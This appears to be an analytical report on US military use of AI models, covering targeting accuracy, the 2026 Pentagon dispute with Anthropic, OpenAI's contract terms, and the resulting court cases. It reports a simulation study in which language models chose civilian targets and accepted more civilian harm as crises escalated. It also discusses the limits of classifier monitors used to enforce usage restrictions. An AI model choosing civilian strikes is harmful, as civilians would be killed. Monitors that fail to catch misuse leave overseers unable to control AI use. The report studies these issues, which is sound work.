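US officials' main argument for military AI is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force to win what he calls a race. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that other supporters argue the tools reduce the strain on commanders and let them take in more information.

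AI does appear to speed up targeting. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Khlaaf warned that speed combined with low accuracy could become "a high tech version of carpet bombing".

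The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that human staff make targeting errors too. They reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test AI separately, but not to ignore how it compares with human staff. If a tool reliably caught more misidentified schools than the existing staff did, refusing to use it because it didn't meet an absolute threshold could lead to more deaths.

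Making that comparison requires records of when AI was used, and the US military doesn't seem to have them. In a joint investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Independent, Shabibi and Croft looked into a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. Khlaaf says it is also unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 160 people.

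### How reliable the models are

Khlaaf's most striking numbers are weaker than they sound. In March 2026 she said that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations and about 50% on average, "not far from flipping a coin". She also cited an Air Force targeting model that people believed was 90% accurate but was 25% accurate in practice. The Maven figures came from an investigation two years earlier, and she gave the Air Force case as an example of problems that predate language models in military decision-making, so neither measures the language models of 2026. The coin comparison is also misleading, because random guessing among many objects would be right much less than half the time. The Air Force example does show how badly a model's performance can drop outside the test setting.

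Drinkall tested language models more directly in October 2025, by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose civilian targets, with violation rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. But these were public models not adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted ones would behave. Developers have since released much stronger models.

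Other evidence is more limited. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry cited a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so its results provide little evidence about newer models, or about systems that give a model the relevant documents to work from. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (November 2025), which is based partly on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, says some military uses already seem feasible but calls operational reliability an essential question.

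Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven, supports military AI but shares some of Khlaaf's doubts. In February 2026 he wrote that no language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully lethal autonomous weapon. He also said such models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", and that over-reliance on them was "a recipe for catastrophe", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). His warning about over-reliance does not rule out limited, supervised uses.

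Khlaaf says current systems shouldn't be involved in targeting at all. She argues that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support. That follows only if human review catches few of the errors. Reviewers who spend 72 seconds on each target might well catch few, but an analyst with a day to check one recommendation could catch many more.

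### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has accepted Khlaaf's basic method before. In a pre-2025 interview carried by SecurityWeek, the Pentagon's AI chief said officials should "determine the precision we are willing to accept" for each use, then build and test against it. Kane and Chaudhry, who favour faster adoption, also want more testing, because soldiers will bypass tools they have learned not to trust. They report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of leading AI vendors cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

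Khlaaf complains that companies are often "grading their own homework", and the Pentagon's independent testers are stretched. They were overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That count covers weapons programmes in general, but the GAO found in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

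## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its agreement with OpenAI

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers let the military use their models for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused and lost its defence work. OpenAI signed and said its contract kept the limits Anthropic had asked for, but Field's main article on the dispute argues that the contract did not.

### From the demand to the designation

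The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

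Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

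The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that he could legally restrict Claude only on Pentagon contract work. Altman announced OpenAI's agreement that evening. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

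### Field's reports on the refusal and the reaction

Field (2026), in *Anthropic refuses Pentagon’s new terms*, covered Amodei's refusal before the deadline passed. She relied mainly on his public statement and qualified most of the rest with "reportedly". She probably got the location of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei wrong, though this doesn't affect the rest of her story. She placed it at the White House, but The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic, places it at the Pentagon. The court order doesn't give a location.

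Field also wrote about tech workers, many of whom sided with Anthropic and asked why their own employers weren't holding the same red lines. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

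Field's article on the workers said contracts worth "hundreds of billions" of dollars were at stake, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, Anthropic presented evidence in court of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions. It had every reason to show the largest loss it could support. Field may have misstated that range.

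### The case that OpenAI "caved"

The Verge published Field's main article on Monday 2 March, as Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* noted. Field (2026), in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, argues that the Pentagon never gave way, and that OpenAI agreed to follow existing law and then presented that law as protection for its red lines. She draws on contract excerpts that OpenAI had published and on named critics, but much of the detail comes from one unnamed person "familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies". Field does not say who employs this person, and someone at a rival company would have a motive to make OpenAI's deal look bad.

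Field's central claim doesn't depend on the source. The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", and every limit that follows refers to law or policy. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary in the Trump administration, also said publicly that the deal was a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and argued that its own contract had better guarantees than Anthropic's original one.

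### The surveillance clause

In the original contract, the Pentagon promised that intelligence work involving "private information" would comply with the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), two intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. It also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

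Field objected that US agencies had run mass surveillance programmes after 9/11 while saying they complied with the same laws. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Verizon customers' phone records every day. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, told his followers that Executive Order 12333 lets the NSA capture Americans' communications by tapping lines abroad. Field added that the Pentagon could buy location data from brokers and use OpenAI's models to map people's movements.

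OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters replied that the Pentagon hadn't asked for this and that the contract didn't permit it. She said no one could use the system on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Field that such qualifiers are "not a complete prohibition" and give OpenAI's leaders flexibility.

The clause's wording supports Field's reading, since data on sale from a broker is not obviously "private information" and monitoring that follows some rule is arguably not "unconstrained". Axios read the clause the same way in *Scoop* (2026), concluding that it left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". Waters' promise went further than anything in the excerpts.

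Field's source also said the Pentagon would not give up its wish to collect and analyse bulk data on Americans. Other reporting supports this. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that Michael had pushed for permission to process commercial data such as location and browsing histories. Anthropic asked for a binding guarantee against it, and the Pentagon refused. Michael nearly confirmed this in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), complaining that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, "but I can't do that?"

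OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. But the published excerpts specify a version only for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023. They name the surveillance laws without specifying a version and refer to other directives only as "applicable". Unpublished parts of the contract may tie more of these rules to their current versions. But as Field points out, an agency can reinterpret a law without changing it, and the courts may take months to overrule the agency.

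### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's stated red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract more narrowly states that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not prohibit this use where no such rule exists.

Field concluded that OpenAI had promised little more than compliance with the 2023 directive, and the text supports her conclusion. That directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be interpreted in many ways. According to The Decoder, Shoker has also criticised the word "direct" because a model could form part of an autonomous weapon as long as it didn't make the final decision.

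Field also compared Altman's phrase "human responsibility for the use of force" with Anthropic's demand for proper human oversight. Someone can be held responsible for a strike after it happens, whereas oversight involves a person before or during the decision. The difference is real, but she was comparing public statements. The contract excerpts don't use the word "responsibility" and instead refer to "human control" and "approval by a human decisionmaker". Field acknowledged that the contracts' definitions weren't public. OpenAI says more generally that its safeguards, the contract, existing law and its security-cleared staff together make it "confident" that its models can't power autonomous weapons.

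Field reminded readers that Amodei does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He objected that today's models aren't good enough. Field overstated slightly in writing that Anthropic is "fully ready to support" these weapons in future, but the point is a useful corrective to admiring coverage of Amodei. Anthropic's position on weapons could change as the technology improves. It rejected mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it "a violation of fundamental rights".

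### Classifiers and the cloud

The contract ties its limits to the law, so OpenAI has to rely on technical safeguards for anything stricter. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack" and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It would verify this partly with classifiers, small models that monitor a larger model's inputs or outputs and can flag or block them.

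According to Field's source, a classifier can't detect whether a human reviewed a decision to strike. This is convincing regardless of who said it, because a classifier checks only the model's inputs and outputs, and the review may happen elsewhere. The source also said a classifier can't distinguish a one-off request to summarise one American's posts from a request that is part of a mass programme. That is true of a single request, but thousands of similar requests would form a pattern that OpenAI could detect if it had access to the logs.

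The source's most damaging claim was that OpenAI's classifiers may not block anything the government considers legal. If so, they could not enforce a red line stricter than the law. The source is the only evidence for this claim. OpenAI contradicted it by claiming "full discretion" in its own description of the deal, but the published contract language does not include that right. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which The Intercept later uncovered, suggests that the Pentagon wanted few blocks but does not show what OpenAI accepted.

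The source also told Field that AI companies working with the Pentagon already used such safeguards, with limited effect. The district court later described a similarly limited safeguard at Anthropic. A monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic's red lines were therefore a "purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means to enforce. If OpenAI runs its classifiers as it describes, it has a control that Anthropic lacked.

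OpenAI's other main safeguard is to run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as computers on board drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Field's source replied that mass surveillance needs the cloud anyway, and that most of the computing that leads up to a strike happens there too.

Anthropic considered and rejected a cloud-only arrangement, according to the Atlantic's reporting, as relayed by The Decoder. It reasoned that drones can connect to distant data centres and that the Pentagon is moving cloud computing closer to the battlefield. Under cloud-only deployment, a drone that loses its connection also loses the model, but the arrangement does little to safeguard against a connected weapon and nothing to safeguard against surveillance.

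### The March amendments

OpenAI published new contract language on 2 March, the day Field's article appeared, and her analysis covers the original text. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides had not formally signed the language when Axios reported on it. By September, OpenAI was saying that the signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

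The amendment largely meets Field's best objection, which was about purchased data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "a significant improvement" in a post quoted by Nolan. But the new language still begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could leave Americans' messages unprotected when an agency collects them while targeting foreigners. Keeping the NSA out reduces that risk. As Bullock noted, the amendment does not address autonomous weapons, so Field's objections on that subject stand.

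The change also weakens her claim that the Pentagon didn't budge. On Friday it had refused Anthropic a binding guarantee on commercial data, and by Monday it had agreed to something close to one for OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios this proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The backlash over the weekend is a likelier explanation for the change. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract and admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

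### Emil Michael's account

Michael told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things that Anthropic's terms did not let him do, including planning strikes. He spent three months going through scenarios with Anthropic. In one, an incoming hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human. By his account, Anthropic said it might allow an exception but wanted him to call each time. Anthropic called this account "patently false".

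Michael also argued that nobody can foresee every exception that a department of three million people will need. This is a strong argument against having a supplier approve uses one by one, but a weaker one against two fixed prohibitions, especially since Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

According to Michael, the turning point came after the January raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military carried out the raid with Palantir, whose software uses Claude. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir how Claude had been used. Michael took this as a hint that Anthropic might cut off its software during an operation. Anthropic denied that account, saying it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

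The district court found little to support his fear. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that to a company he seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

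### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic.

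On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic on the other designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motives. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

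In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the supply-chain label. That includes OpenAI, which says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. It would now have to consider whether the Pentagon might respond to a withdrawal by labeling it a supply-chain risk too.

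On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

### The move off Claude, and Google's agreement

In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. It missed that deadline. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work, including everything on Maven, had moved to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

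In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying the switch had no operational impact. Michael said soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Both men have an interest in the switch looking smooth. The government had not cut all ties with Anthropic. The district court cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

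Google is among the companies that gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Its 2026 agreement extended its Pentagon work to classified networks, but the government had not released that contract when The Intercept published the records it had sued for. Under Hegseth's January order, the contract should contain the "any lawful use" clause. If Google negotiated any exceptions, there are fewer company commitments to compare them with than in OpenAI's case, because Google deleted its commitments on weapons and surveillance in 2025.
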